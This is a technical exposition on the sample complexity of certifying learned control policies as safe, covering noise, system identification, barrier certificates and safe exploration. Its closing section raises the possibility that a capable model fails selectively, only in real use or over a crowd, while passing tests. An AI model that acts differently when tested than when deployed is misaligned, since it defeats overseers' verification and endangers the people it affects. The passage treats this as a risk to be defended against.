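Process noise obscures the effect of the inputs without making the inputs larger, so the standard error of b is σ/(σ_u√n). The number of steps needed for a given precision is therefore proportional to σ². With σ_u = 0.1, a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 steps at σ = 0.05, 10,000 at σ = 0.10 and 40,000 at σ = 0.20. The number of steps is also proportional to σ² when the tester places the machine in chosen states, because noise does not affect where those transitions start.

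For the coefficient a, inputs and noise both contribute to the excitation, and the standard error is

σ · √((1 − a²) / (n(b²σ_u² + σ²))).

This error grows in proportion to σ when the noise is weak compared with the inputs, and levels off at √((1 − a²)/n) when the noise is strong. Tsiamis and colleagues give the general rule that the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the excitation in the weakest direction divided by the size of the process noise.

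### Telling candidate systems apart

Sometimes the verifier already has a short list of possible dynamics, such as known models of a car on dry road, wet road and ice. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear System Identification from a Finite Set* (Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli, 2024) studies how long a run must be to identify the right model with error probability β.

Their lower bound takes a simple form when two candidates have one state and differ only in how strongly they respond to the input, by Δb:

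T ≥ 2 ln(1/(2.4β)) · σ²/(Δb²σ_u²).

With β = 5%, Δb = 0.1 and inputs as strong as the noise, any method that is reliable for all the candidates needs at least 424 steps. Doubling σ_u/σ reduces this minimum to 106. If the candidates also differ in A, the bound has another term for the excitation from the noise, and the noise level cancels in that term, as it did for the cart.

Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli also prove an upper bound for the maximum likelihood method, which picks the candidate that makes the data most probable. The bound has the same three excitation terms, does not assume stability, and contains the logarithm of the number of candidates. But its constants are so large that it rarely applies. For the two candidates above, it would require inputs about 270 times as strong as the noise, however long the run, though a direct calculation shows that 1,080 steps are enough when the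 inputs and noise are equally strong.

The method also assumes that one of the candidates matches the real system exactly. *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set* (2026) drops this assumption and gives a lower bound on the failure probability of any method. An imperfect list of candidates can be better than none, but a certificate would have to allow for the difference between the chosen candidate and the real system.

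### Errors in the readings

Measurement noise adds no excitation, and it biases plain least squares. Suppose the cart's policy acts on the exact offset, but the verifier's recordings are y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v has standard deviation σ_v. Plain least squares on the recordings divides Σ y(t+1)y(t) by Σ y(t)². The sensor errors are independent from step to step, so on average they add nothing to the first sum, but they add σ_v² per step to the second. As the data grow, the estimate therefore approaches

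a · V/(V + σ_v²).

Sensor noise biases the estimate toward zero, an effect statisticians call attenuation. With σ = 0.12 and σ_v = 0.05, the estimate settles at 0.871 instead of 0.9. Even a sensor error of 0.009, about 3% of the cart's typical offset, shifts the estimate by 0.001, which equals the tolerance at this noise level. More process noise reduces the bias because it increases V. With σ_v still at 0.05 but σ lowered to 0.06, the estimate would settle at 0.795.

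Whether the bias is dangerous depends on how the verifier obtains σ. Suppose σ is 0.125, which makes the policy unsafe with q = 1.25%, and the verifier knows this σ from another source. The attenuated coefficient makes the policy's corrections look stronger than they are, so the computed violation probability is 0.80%. Enough data would then almost guarantee a false certificate. If the verifier instead estimates σ from the prediction errors, which include the sensor noise, the computed probability for the safe cart at σ = 0.12 is 1.37%, and enough data would lead to a false refutation.

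One remedy is to use the previous reading as an instrumental variable, a quantity related to the true state but not to the error in the current reading. The estimate becomes

â = Σ y(t+1)y(t−1) / Σ y(t)y(t−1).

Each product now contains readings from different times, so the sensor errors average out in both sums. Per step, the numerator approaches a²V and the denominator approaches aV, so their ratio approaches a. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations*, prove that this method has the same √((m + n)/T) error rate as least squares on exact readings, for n states and m inputs. For the cart with σ = 0.12 and σ_v = 0.05, estimating a this way takes about a third more data than with a perfect sensor.

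Their proof requires the matrix A to be invertible. If a were zero, the previous reading would contain no information about the current state, and the denominator would be zero. They also analyse a method that corrects for the sensor's contribution to the sums. Standard methods for systems with hidden states avoid the bias too, but they estimate about mn/(m + n) times as many parameters, or three times as many for a drone with twelve states and four inputs.

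Sensor errors also affect exit counts. If the verifier labels each run by its final reading, the cart at σ = 0.10 with σ_v = 0.05 appears to fail in 0.61% of runs instead of 0.26%, and the minimum number of rollouts rises from 665 to about 3,000. At σ = 0.12 it appears to fail in 1.56% of runs, which makes a safe policy look unsafe.

### Noise with a known bound

Gaussian noise can take any value, but many physical disturbances cannot. If the verifier knows that no push exceeds w̄, it can discard every coefficient that would imply a larger one. Set-membership estimation keeps the coefficients for which

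|x(t+1) − a·x(t)| ≤ w̄

at every recorded step. No averaging is involved, and a single step can exclude a candidate for good.

A candidate that is too high by g implies that the push at time t was w(t) − g·x(t). If the real push was within g|x(t)| of the bound on the relevant side, the implied push exceeds the bound, which rules out the candidate. For uniform noise, this happens with probability g|x(t)|/(2w̄) at each step, so excluding the candidate takes a number of steps proportional to 1/g. With least squares, the same error must be detected as a shift in an average, which takes a number of steps proportional to 1/g².

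For a cart with uniform noise and σ = 0.12, confining the coefficient to within 0.001 of its true value at 95% confidence takes about 7,000 steps, compared with 730,000 for least squares. Ten times the precision takes 70,000 steps, compared with 73 million for least squares.

In *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) proved that the error shrinks as 1/T for linear systems. Their bound gets much worse as the number of states grows, but they did not see this in simulations and suspect that the proof is loose. In a simulation based on the flight dynamics of a Boeing 747, set membership gave smaller uncertainty sets than 90% confidence regions from least squares.

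Zeng, Yu and Ozay (2025) then proved in *System Identification Under Bounded Noise* that no method can beat the 1/T rate in general. Under Gaussian noise, the relative entropy between the trajectories of two systems that differ by ε grows as Tε², which gives the familiar 1/√T rate. Under bounded noise, the relative entropy is usually infinite, because one system can produce transitions that are impossible in the other. Zeng and colleagues therefore use the total variation distance, which grows no faster than a multiple of Tε, so telling the systems apart takes at least about 1/ε steps.

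They also showed that the least-squares error still shrinks at 1/√T when the noise is bounded, because least squares never uses the bound. Moving the least-squares estimate to the nearest point in the membership set fixes this. In a simulation with four states, the combined estimate was as accurate as least squares on short runs and improved at the faster rate on long ones. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) extends the approach to bilinear systems, whose dynamics can include products of states and inputs.

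The advantage of set membership over least squares depends on how often pushes come close to the bound. If the noise is Gaussian but cut off at four standard deviations, almost none do. Set membership then needs about 15 million steps to determine the cart's coefficient to within 0.001, about twenty times as many as least squares. It needs fewer steps than least squares only when the required precision is finer than about 0.00005, the point at which both methods need about 300 million steps.

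The noise bound must also be accurate. If it is too high, the set stops shrinking at a size proportional to the excess. Suppose the verifier assumes a bound 5% above the true value of 0.208 for the cart with uniform noise. The largest real push then falls 0.0104 short of the assumed bound, so a transition that starts from 0.8 cannot exclude a coefficient error smaller than 0.013. If the assumed bound is too low, the set may exclude the true coefficient, and any safety claim based on the set is void.

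Li and colleagues also show how to learn the noise bound. They find the smallest bound consistent with the data, which is never above the true one, and add an allowance that shrinks as 1/T. The set still shrinks as 1/T, though the factor that depends on the number of states is somewhat larger. Truly Gaussian noise has no bound to learn, and set membership does not converge.

Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, adapt the idea to unbounded noise by limiting the average squared push instead of each push. Assuming too low a variance eventually leaves the set empty, which reveals the mistake, but there is no such sign when the assumed variance is too high. For the cart, if the assumed standard deviation is 5% too high, every coefficient value within 0.14 of the true one stays in the set, regardless of the amount of data. Even with the correct variance, the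 guaranteed error shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so ten times the precision can take 10,000 times the data. The method's advantage is that engineers can use the set directly in standard methods for designing robust controllers.

### Noise in barrier certificates

Noise affects a barrier certificate in two places, the averages that the verifier computes and the bound that it can prove. For the quadratic function B(x) = Px², let f be the expected next state, so that the next value of B is

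P(f + w)² = P(f² + 2fw + w²).

Its mean is Pf² + Pσ². For Gaussian noise, the terms 2fw and w² are uncorrelated, with variances 4f²σ² and 2σ⁴, so the variance of the next value is

P²(4f²σ² + 2σ⁴).

In the sampling method of Salamati and colleagues, the number of noise draws per state is proportional to this variance. The variance grows as σ² where the expected next state, f, is large compared with the noise, and as σ⁴ where the noise is larger, with the changeover at σ = √2·|f|. Near the edge of the cart's safe set, f is 0.9 and the σ² term accounts for almost all of the variance. At the centre, f is zero and only the σ⁴ term remains.

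Higher-degree polynomials are more sensitive to noise. For B(x) = Px⁴, the variance at the centre is 96P²σ⁸, so doubling σ multiplies the number of draws needed there by 256.

The term Pσ² in the mean is a more serious problem, because more data cannot remove it. It is the amount by which noise alone raises the expected value of B at each step. Suppose the cart starts within x₀ of the centre, and choose P = 1/x₀², so that B is 1 at the start and 1/x₀² at the edge. The bound on q then simplifies to

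q ≤ x₀² + Hσ².

With x₀ = 0.05 and a horizon of one step, this function can prove the 1% limit only up to σ = 0.087, although the cart itself would stay within 1% up to σ ≈ 0.39. A longer horizon lowers the certificate's noise limit further. Salamati and colleagues' expression for the increase per step adds up contributions from all state variables, so a system with twelve equally noisy states has twelve times the increase of a system with one, if each state has the same weight in B.

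The number of noise draws required rises steeply as σ approaches the certificate's limit. The error allowed in each average can be no larger than what remains of the 1%, which is 0.0075 − σ² in units of x². If each average may exceed this allowance with probability 5%, the Chebyshev formula requires at least 6,500 draws per state at σ = 0.05, 344,000 at σ = 0.08 and 45 million at σ = 0.086. Most of the increase comes from the shrinking allowance rather than the growing variance.

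Much of this data requirement comes from using the same allowance for every state. The averages vary most near the edge, but the policy's correction there lowers the expected value of B and leaves plenty of room for error. A verifier that set the allowance separately for each state would need at most about 1,350 draws per state at σ = 0.08.

Additive noise does not affect how densely the verifier must sample the states. The noise contributes the same term, Pσ², at every state, so this term drops out of the Lipschitz constant that Salamati and colleagues derive for quadratic functions.

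### Heavy tails and noise that varies with the state

The variance formula for Px² assumes Gaussian noise. For other symmetric distributions, its 2σ⁴ term becomes E[w⁴] − σ⁴, which can be much larger. For the earlier mixture, in which 5% of pushes have a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 0.10, this term is 3.3 times the Gaussian value for the same overall σ. For Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the term is infinite, so Chebyshev's inequality gives no valid number of draws.

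Capping the barrier function B at λ keeps its variance finite under any noise. B only has to reach λ in the unsafe set, so the verifier can replace it with the smaller of B and λ. Capping cannot raise the expected value at the next step. The capped function is no longer a polynomial, so the verifier has to cap B after the search and check the result on fresh draws.

Heavy tails also increase the amount of data needed for high confidence. If only the variance of the noise is known, the Chebyshev bound for a plain average requires a number of samples proportional to 1/β instead of ln(1/β). Going from 95% to 99.999% confidence then takes 5,000 times as much data instead of about four times as much.

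Robust estimators largely remove the need for this extra data. *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a set of points, which a few extreme values barely move. Its bounds nearly match those for Gaussian noise, apart from an extra factor for the dimension, even when the noise has no finite moments above the fourth. *Boosting-Enabled Robust System Identification of Partially Observed LTI Systems Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) assumes only finite variance but requires several independent trajectories.

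These methods recover the coefficients of the dynamics, which are only part of what a safety estimate requires. They work by limiting the influence of extreme pushes, which are the ones that take the cart out of the safe set. The verifier still has to learn the tail of the noise separately or count how often the cart leaves the set.

Noise that varies with the state causes a similar problem. Suppose the cart's σ is 0.10 within half a unit of the line and 0.13 further out, where the ground is rougher. Starting from 0.8, the policy fails in 1.56% of runs and is unsafe. In normal operation the cart spends only about 3% of its time on the rough ground, so the pooled estimate of σ is 0.101 and the computed violation probability is 0.28%. If the verifier uses only the steps that start on rough ground, it gets the right σ but needs a run about thirty times as long.

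The estimate of a still works when the noise varies with the state, because the pushes have mean zero in every state. A barrier certificate must be adjusted, because Pσ² now varies with the state and its slope adds to the Lipschitz constant. Where the noise level jumps, as at the border of the rough ground, no finite Lipschitz constant exists, so the verifier has to treat the two regions separately.

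### Scaling rules

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The tolerated error in a coefficient is ε.

| Setting | Data needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting exits, σ near the noise limit | Inverse square of the distance to the limit | q approaches q_max, from either side |
| Coefficient a, process noise only | (1 − a²)/ε², whatever σ is | Noise also moves the state |
| Response to an input of fixed strength | σ²/(σ_u²ε²) | Noise blurs the signal without adding to it |
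| Candidates that differ by Δb in their response to the input | σ²/(σ_u²Δb²) | Relative entropy per step is proportional to (σ_uΔb/σ)² |
| Plain least squares with sensor errors | No amount is enough for a small ε | The estimate approaches a·V/(V + σ_v²) |
| Previous reading as an instrument | 1/ε² | Errors at different times average out |
| Bounded noise, exact bound known | 1/ε if pushes often come near the bound | One extreme push can exclude a candidate |
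| Bounded noise, assumed bound too high | No amount is enough for a small ε | Real pushes never reach the assumed bound |
| Averages of the barrier Px², fixed allowance | σ² for weak noise, σ⁴ for strong noise | Variance P²(4f²σ² + 2σ⁴) |
| Bound proved by the barrier Px² | More data cannot lower it below x₀² + Hσ² | Noise raises the expected value by Pσ² per step |

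## Whether the needed data can be collected safely and match deployment

The sample counts so far are for a verifier that can sample the most informative states. When a policy is close to its limit, these states are often close to the unsafe set. To count how often the cart leaves the safe set from 0.8, the verifier has to start it there repeatedly, and on a real machine every exit may be a crash.

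The table shows how many exits to expect while certifying the cart at σ = 0.12 with four kinds of data.

| Data | Number needed | Expected exits during collection |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts from 0.8, labelled safe or unsafe | 3.1 million | 30,500 |
| Transitions from 0.8, position recorded | 0.83 million | 8,100 |
| Steps of one long run, linear dynamics | 2.5 million | 700 steps outside the safe set |
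| Transitions from 0.5, linear dynamics | 1.2 million | 3 |

Starting at 0.5 takes about 40% more transitions than starting at 0.8, but it almost eliminates the exits. This result depends on the dynamics being linear and the noise being no stronger at 0.8 than at 0.5.

### Learning a linear system without an unsafe step

The verifier may not know at first which starting states are safe. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for linear dynamics x(t+1) = A x(t), where the learner knows only that the matrix A belongs to some set of candidates. The learner may start from a state only if every remaining candidate keeps the next state in the safe set. Each observation rules out candidates, so more starting states become permissible. If linear inequalities describe the safe set and the candidates, a linear program can find the permissible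 states.

In one of their examples, two state variables must both stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and the other two lie between 0 and 1. At first the only permissible start is (1, 1), which even the largest possible entries would send only to (3, 3). Suppose the system moves to (1, 2). The first row of A must then be (1, 0), and the entries of the second row must add up to 2. The start (2, 1) is now permissible, because every remaining candidate sends it to a point between (2, 2) and (2, 3). If the system lands on (2, 3), the second row must be (1, 1), so A is fully determined. A learner that had to choose all its starting states in advance could only have used (1, 1), and could not have determined A.

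Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if safe learning is possible, it takes at most n measurements for a system with n states. If the learner must also learn how the inputs affect the state, the limit is n plus the number of inputs. Their algorithm either recovers the dynamics or proves that no safe sequence of experiments can do so.

These counts assume exact observations and no noise. Without noise, a single step from any start other than 0 would be enough to determine the cart's coefficient. With noise, n measurements don't determine the matrix. Ahmadi and colleagues can still compute the permissible one-step starts when the disturbances or measurement errors have a known bound, but they leave a statistical treatment of random noise to future work.

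The cart with uniform noise illustrates the bounded case. At σ = 0.12, no push exceeds 0.208. If the verifier knows only that the coefficient is between 0 and 1, it may start the cart up to 0.79 from the line. Once the data show that the coefficient is below 0.99, a start at 0.8 is also allowed, and if the coefficient is known to be 0.9, the limit rises to 0.88. Gaussian noise has no bound, so this rule would not allow any starting position.

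### Widening a set of safe controls

With unbounded noise, the learner has to accept a small probability of leaving the safe region during experiments. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, accept this risk for continuous-time systems with random disturbances. Each control is a rule with m adjustable parameters, and the goal is to predict the distribution of the state under each setting of those parameters.

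Before the method can start, the user must supply at least one setting that is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, and at least one that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, returns the system to a region from which it can restart. Without restarts, the learner could not collect independent runs from the same initial distribution.

The method also assumes that the probability density of the state varies smoothly with the control parameters, time and the state itself. The smoothness ν is roughly the number of derivatives whose average squared size is finite. It must exceed both n/2 and (m + 1)/2, where n is the number of state variables.

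In each round, the learner runs one setting Q times and estimates the density of the state, the probability of being safe and the probability of being able to restart. Kernel regression extends these estimates to untried settings and gives an uncertainty for each. The learner then picks the most uncertain setting whose lower confidence bounds on both probabilities meet the required levels. It stops when the uncertainty is below a tolerance η for every permitted setting. As in Gaussian-process verification, the confidence bounds require a known limit on how large and rough the unknown functions are.

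If ν is at least n + m + 1 and Q is of order N³, the theorem guarantees that the method stops after N rounds, where N is of order η⁻³. The total number of runs is therefore of order η⁻¹², so ten times the accuracy could take a trillion times as many runs. The exponent falls from 12 towards 4 as the system becomes smoother. These numbers of runs are sufficient, not necessary, and they cover predictions for all the permitted controls. Estimating the violation probability of a single control takes on the order of η⁻² runs.

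The safety guarantee is also weaker than a limit on the violation probability q, because it only limits the chance that the system is outside the safe set at any given moment. If different runs leave the set briefly at different times, a 1% chance at each of 100 moments can make it nearly certain that a run leaves at some point.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle moving in a two-dimensional space that contained a patch of strong disturbances. After 1,000 rounds, they compared the predicted safety probabilities with simulated ones for 1,000 controls.

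| Allowed probability of being unsafe, and of failing to reach the restart region | Mean squared error of the predicted safety probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

Predictions improved as the limit loosened because the learner could try more controls. Under the strictest limit, the model was nearly useless across the large part of the range that remained unexplored. The accuracy guarantee applies only inside the permitted set, so it still holds. Exploration also slowed near the limit because the learner needs a very precise estimate before it may try a control that only just meets the requirement.

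### When the evidence comes too late

In some systems, no safe experiment can provide enough evidence, however long the learner continues. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt*, analyses these cases using the idea of commitment. Suppose two models are plausible, and the better way of operating under one is unsafe under the other. The controller commits when it takes the first action after which no safe continuation exists under the other model. Only observations made before that action can justify it, because the action's result arrives too late.

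Saligrama's main example is a device with a thermal reserve of 2 units that never refills. Each command u, between 0 and 1, earns a reward of u. The command also uses u² units of the reserve if the device is worn, and none if it is healthy. After each command, a sensor gives a reading with standard deviation 1 and a mean of u for a worn device or 0 for a healthy one.

Each command u adds u²/2 to the relative entropy available for telling the two devices apart. As long as the controller stays safe for a worn device, its squared commands sum to at most 2, so the total relative entropy is at most 1. Waiting longer or using smaller commands cannot raise this limit.

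Suppose the device runs for 1,000 rounds, and a worn one may overheat with probability at most one in a million. The argument that gave the minimum number of rollouts also implies that any controller that commits with probability at most one in a million on a worn device commits with probability at most 9.5% on a healthy one. A controller that does not commit can earn at most √(2 × 1,000), or about 45, while one that knew the device was healthy would earn 1,000. A controller that does not know therefore averages at most about 136 on a healthy device. The true maximum is much lower because the readings are Gaussian. Even with the best test, the controller would commit on a healthy device with probability only about 0.04%, so its average stays close to 45.

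Saligrama's general theorem includes a simpler bound for such problems. Let G be the reward that only commitment can earn, I the largest relative entropy available beforehand, and α the largest permitted probability of committing under the other model. Apart from a small correction for unsafe runs, the average loss is at least

G · (½e^(−I) − α).

For the device, this bound guarantees a loss of 18% of G. The 9.5% limit on commitment guarantees a loss of about 90%, and the calculation for Gaussian readings shows that the controller loses almost all of G. Saligrama proves a similar result for linear systems with a quadratic cost, where the controller does not know which of two inputs uses up a hidden safety margin.

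The same limit applies to a verifier certifying full-power operation. A verdict with 5% error on each side requires a relative entropy of at least 2.65, but tests that are safe for a worn device provide at most 1 in total, however many are run. A better sensor could make the verdict possible, but its noise would have to fall from 1 to about 0.43.

The obstacle also disappears if the reserve refills. With a refill of 0.1 units per round, the controller can keep testing indefinitely, and after about 256 rounds the evidence is on average strong enough for the limit of one in a million. A sensor that reads the remaining reserve directly also removes the obstacle. After a test that would use 1 unit on a worn device, the two possible reserve levels stay 1 unit apart, so every later reading adds evidence without further wear.

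Limited evidence can still help if the controller can act on a shorter list of possibilities. In another simulation, one of eight components had a fault and the controller had 36 rounds to look for it. It narrowed the list to a single component in only 10.6% of trials, but to 3.6 components on average. Choosing actions that were safe whichever remaining component was faulty recovered 28% of the reward lost by not knowing where the fault was.

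### A braking example in which learning works

Saligrama's braking example is a case where safe learning succeeds. A vehicle starts each run at distance D from a wall, at a speed v that the controller selects, and brakes as hard as it can. If its braking strength is θ, it stops after a distance of v²/(2θ). The highest safe speed is therefore

v = √(2Dθ).

Suppose D = 1 and the true braking strength is 1, but the controller knows only that the strength is between 0.5 and 1.5. If the controller assumes the worst value, its speed is 1.00, compared with an ideal speed of 1.41. Each run also provides a measurement of θ with a standard deviation of 0.3.

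If the controller averages the measurements and substitutes the result into the formula, the vehicle hits the wall whenever the average is above the true value. This happens half the time, whether after 10 runs or 10,000, because the formula aims to stop the vehicle exactly at the wall and leaves no margin for an error in the estimate. More data reduce the distance by which the vehicle would overshoot, but not the probability that it does. If the controller substitutes the average from the second run onward, it has an 82% chance of at least one collision by run 11 and 94% by run 101.

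Subtracting an allowance from the average solves this. For a 1% chance of collision in the next run, the allowance must be at least

2.326 × 0.3/√n

after n runs. With 100 runs this is 0.070, and the typical speed is 1.36. With 10,000 runs it is 0.007, and the speed is within half a percent of the ideal. A guarantee that covers all runs at once needs a somewhat larger allowance. Saligrama gives a rule of this kind whose total loss over T runs grows only as √(T ln T), so the average loss per run tends to zero. It caused no collisions in 20,000 simulated sequences of 5,000 runs each.

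Learning succeeds for the vehicle because hard braking is both the safe action and the informative one, and the vehicle can repeat it without using anything up. The device's informative commands, by contrast, use up the reserve it needs to stay safe.

### Assumptions that keep safe experiments available

Prajapat and colleagues prove that a controller can explore a nonlinear system as far as safety permits without resetting it. Their algorithm keeps a set of dynamics models that fit the data. It executes only plans that are safe under every model in the set and that end in a known safe region. Among these plans, it looks for one that would reach an uncertain state under at least one of the models. If the system reaches that state, the algorithm gets an informative measurement there. If not, the algorithm learns from the deviation that the model was wrong along the way.

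With high probability, the system stays safe throughout and the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds. By then, the algorithm can verify essentially every policy that exploration could reach and that satisfies the safety constraints by a margin of at least ε. Halving the tolerance for errors in the dynamics at least quadruples the bound on the number of rounds.

Several assumptions exclude systems like the device that never recovers its reserve. They require a known region in which the controller can keep the system indefinitely under every plausible model. The controller must also be able to move the system between any two states in that region within a fixed time, but a worn device cannot go from a low reserve back to a high one. Finally, the controller must observe the full state, which for the device would include the hidden reserve.

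The result covers only safe policies that can be reached from already verified ones by a continuous path through other safe policies. If a slow manoeuvre and a fast one are both safe but everything in between fails, an algorithm that starts from the slow one might never find the fast one. The dynamics must also be smooth enough for a Gaussian process to learn, with a known limit on their roughness, which rules out abrupt changes such as hitting a wall.

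Finally, the noise must have a known bound, and ε cannot be smaller than a certain multiple of that bound. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the algorithm will find policies very close to the constraints. It also doesn't apply to the cart with Gaussian noise, because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

### From the test to deployment

Data collected safely can still fail to match deployment conditions. A certificate covers the noise distribution and starting states that the samples came from. At σ = 0.10, the cart meets the 1% limit on violation probability when it starts at 0.8, but its violation probability is 1.2% when it starts at 0.86. It also exceeds the limit from 0.8 if the noise in deployment is 21% stronger than in the tests.

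As with errors in a learned model, the violation probability can rise from testing to deployment by at most the total variation distance between complete runs in the two settings, but this bound is loose. When the cart's σ rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the distance is 4.6 percentage points, while the violation probability rises by only 0.29 percentage points.

A limit on the ratio between the two distributions can be more useful. If no kind of starting state is more than r times as common in deployment as in testing, and nothing else changes, the violation probability is at most r times as high in deployment. With r = 3, guaranteeing a 1% limit in deployment requires showing a limit of one third of a percent in testing, which takes 898 clean rollouts instead of 299. If deployment includes starting states that the tests could never produce, r is infinite and the argument gives no guarantee.

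Monitoring after deployment can detect some changes. If the dynamics are known, about 160 recorded pushes are enough to distinguish σ = 0.10 from the unsafe level of 0.1204, with a 5% error rate in each direction. The same check takes about 600,000 pushes for the cart at σ = 0.12, because that is so close to the unsafe level.

A policy often has to work in places where conditions differ and nobody has tested it. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, address this with scenario optimisation. They treat each environment as a Markov decision process whose parameters come from an unknown distribution. They learn an interval model of each environment in a sample, then bound the risk that the policy performs below a stated level in a new environment from the same distribution. The bound accounts for both the environments not sampled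 and the errors in the learned models. The user can accept a higher risk in exchange for a better performance level.

A calculation for the cart shows how the two sources of uncertainty combine. Suppose the noise level varies from track to track, and the verifier tests the policy on randomly chosen tracks with 299 rollouts each. If more than 1% of all tracks are unsafe, a random track fails its test with probability at least 0.95%, because an unsafe track passes at most 5% of the time. If 314 tracks all pass, which takes about 94,000 rollouts, the verifier can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy is safe on at least 99% of tracks.

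One rollout without a violation on each of 299 random tracks also supports a limit of 1%, but only on the average violation probability across tracks, just as random starting states support only a limit on the average over starts. Neither test supports a limit for tracks from a different distribution, such as tracks in a country with icy winters when all the sampled tracks were in a warm one.

### Failures that are not random

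The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its research agenda that a capable model might choose when to fail, whereas learning theory treats the failures that remain after training and testing as random.

The cart's policy cannot distinguish a test from real use, because its action depends only on the current offset. A policy with a memory, a camera or access to messages may be able to. If it fails only in real use, 299 clean test runs are no evidence about its violation probability there. Test runs and deployment runs are then not exchangeable, and a larger test of the same kind would not help.

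The timing of failures also matters when the true violation probability is 1%. Suppose a drone makes 10,000 flights, of which 100 pass over a crowd. If failures occur at random, about 100 flights fail, and on average one of them is over the crowd. A policy that failed selectively could have the same failure rate but fail on every flight over the crowd.

A verifier can avoid relying on the policy's behaviour by certifying a limit on its actions instead. For the cart at σ = 0.10, any action that leaves the expected next position within 0.767 of the line keeps the violation probability for that step at or below 1%. A simple device that replaces all other actions with the ordinary correction would therefore keep the cart within the limit from 0.8, whatever the policy chose. The verifier would still need data on the motion and the noise, but would not have to assume that the policy behaves in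 use as it did in the tests.
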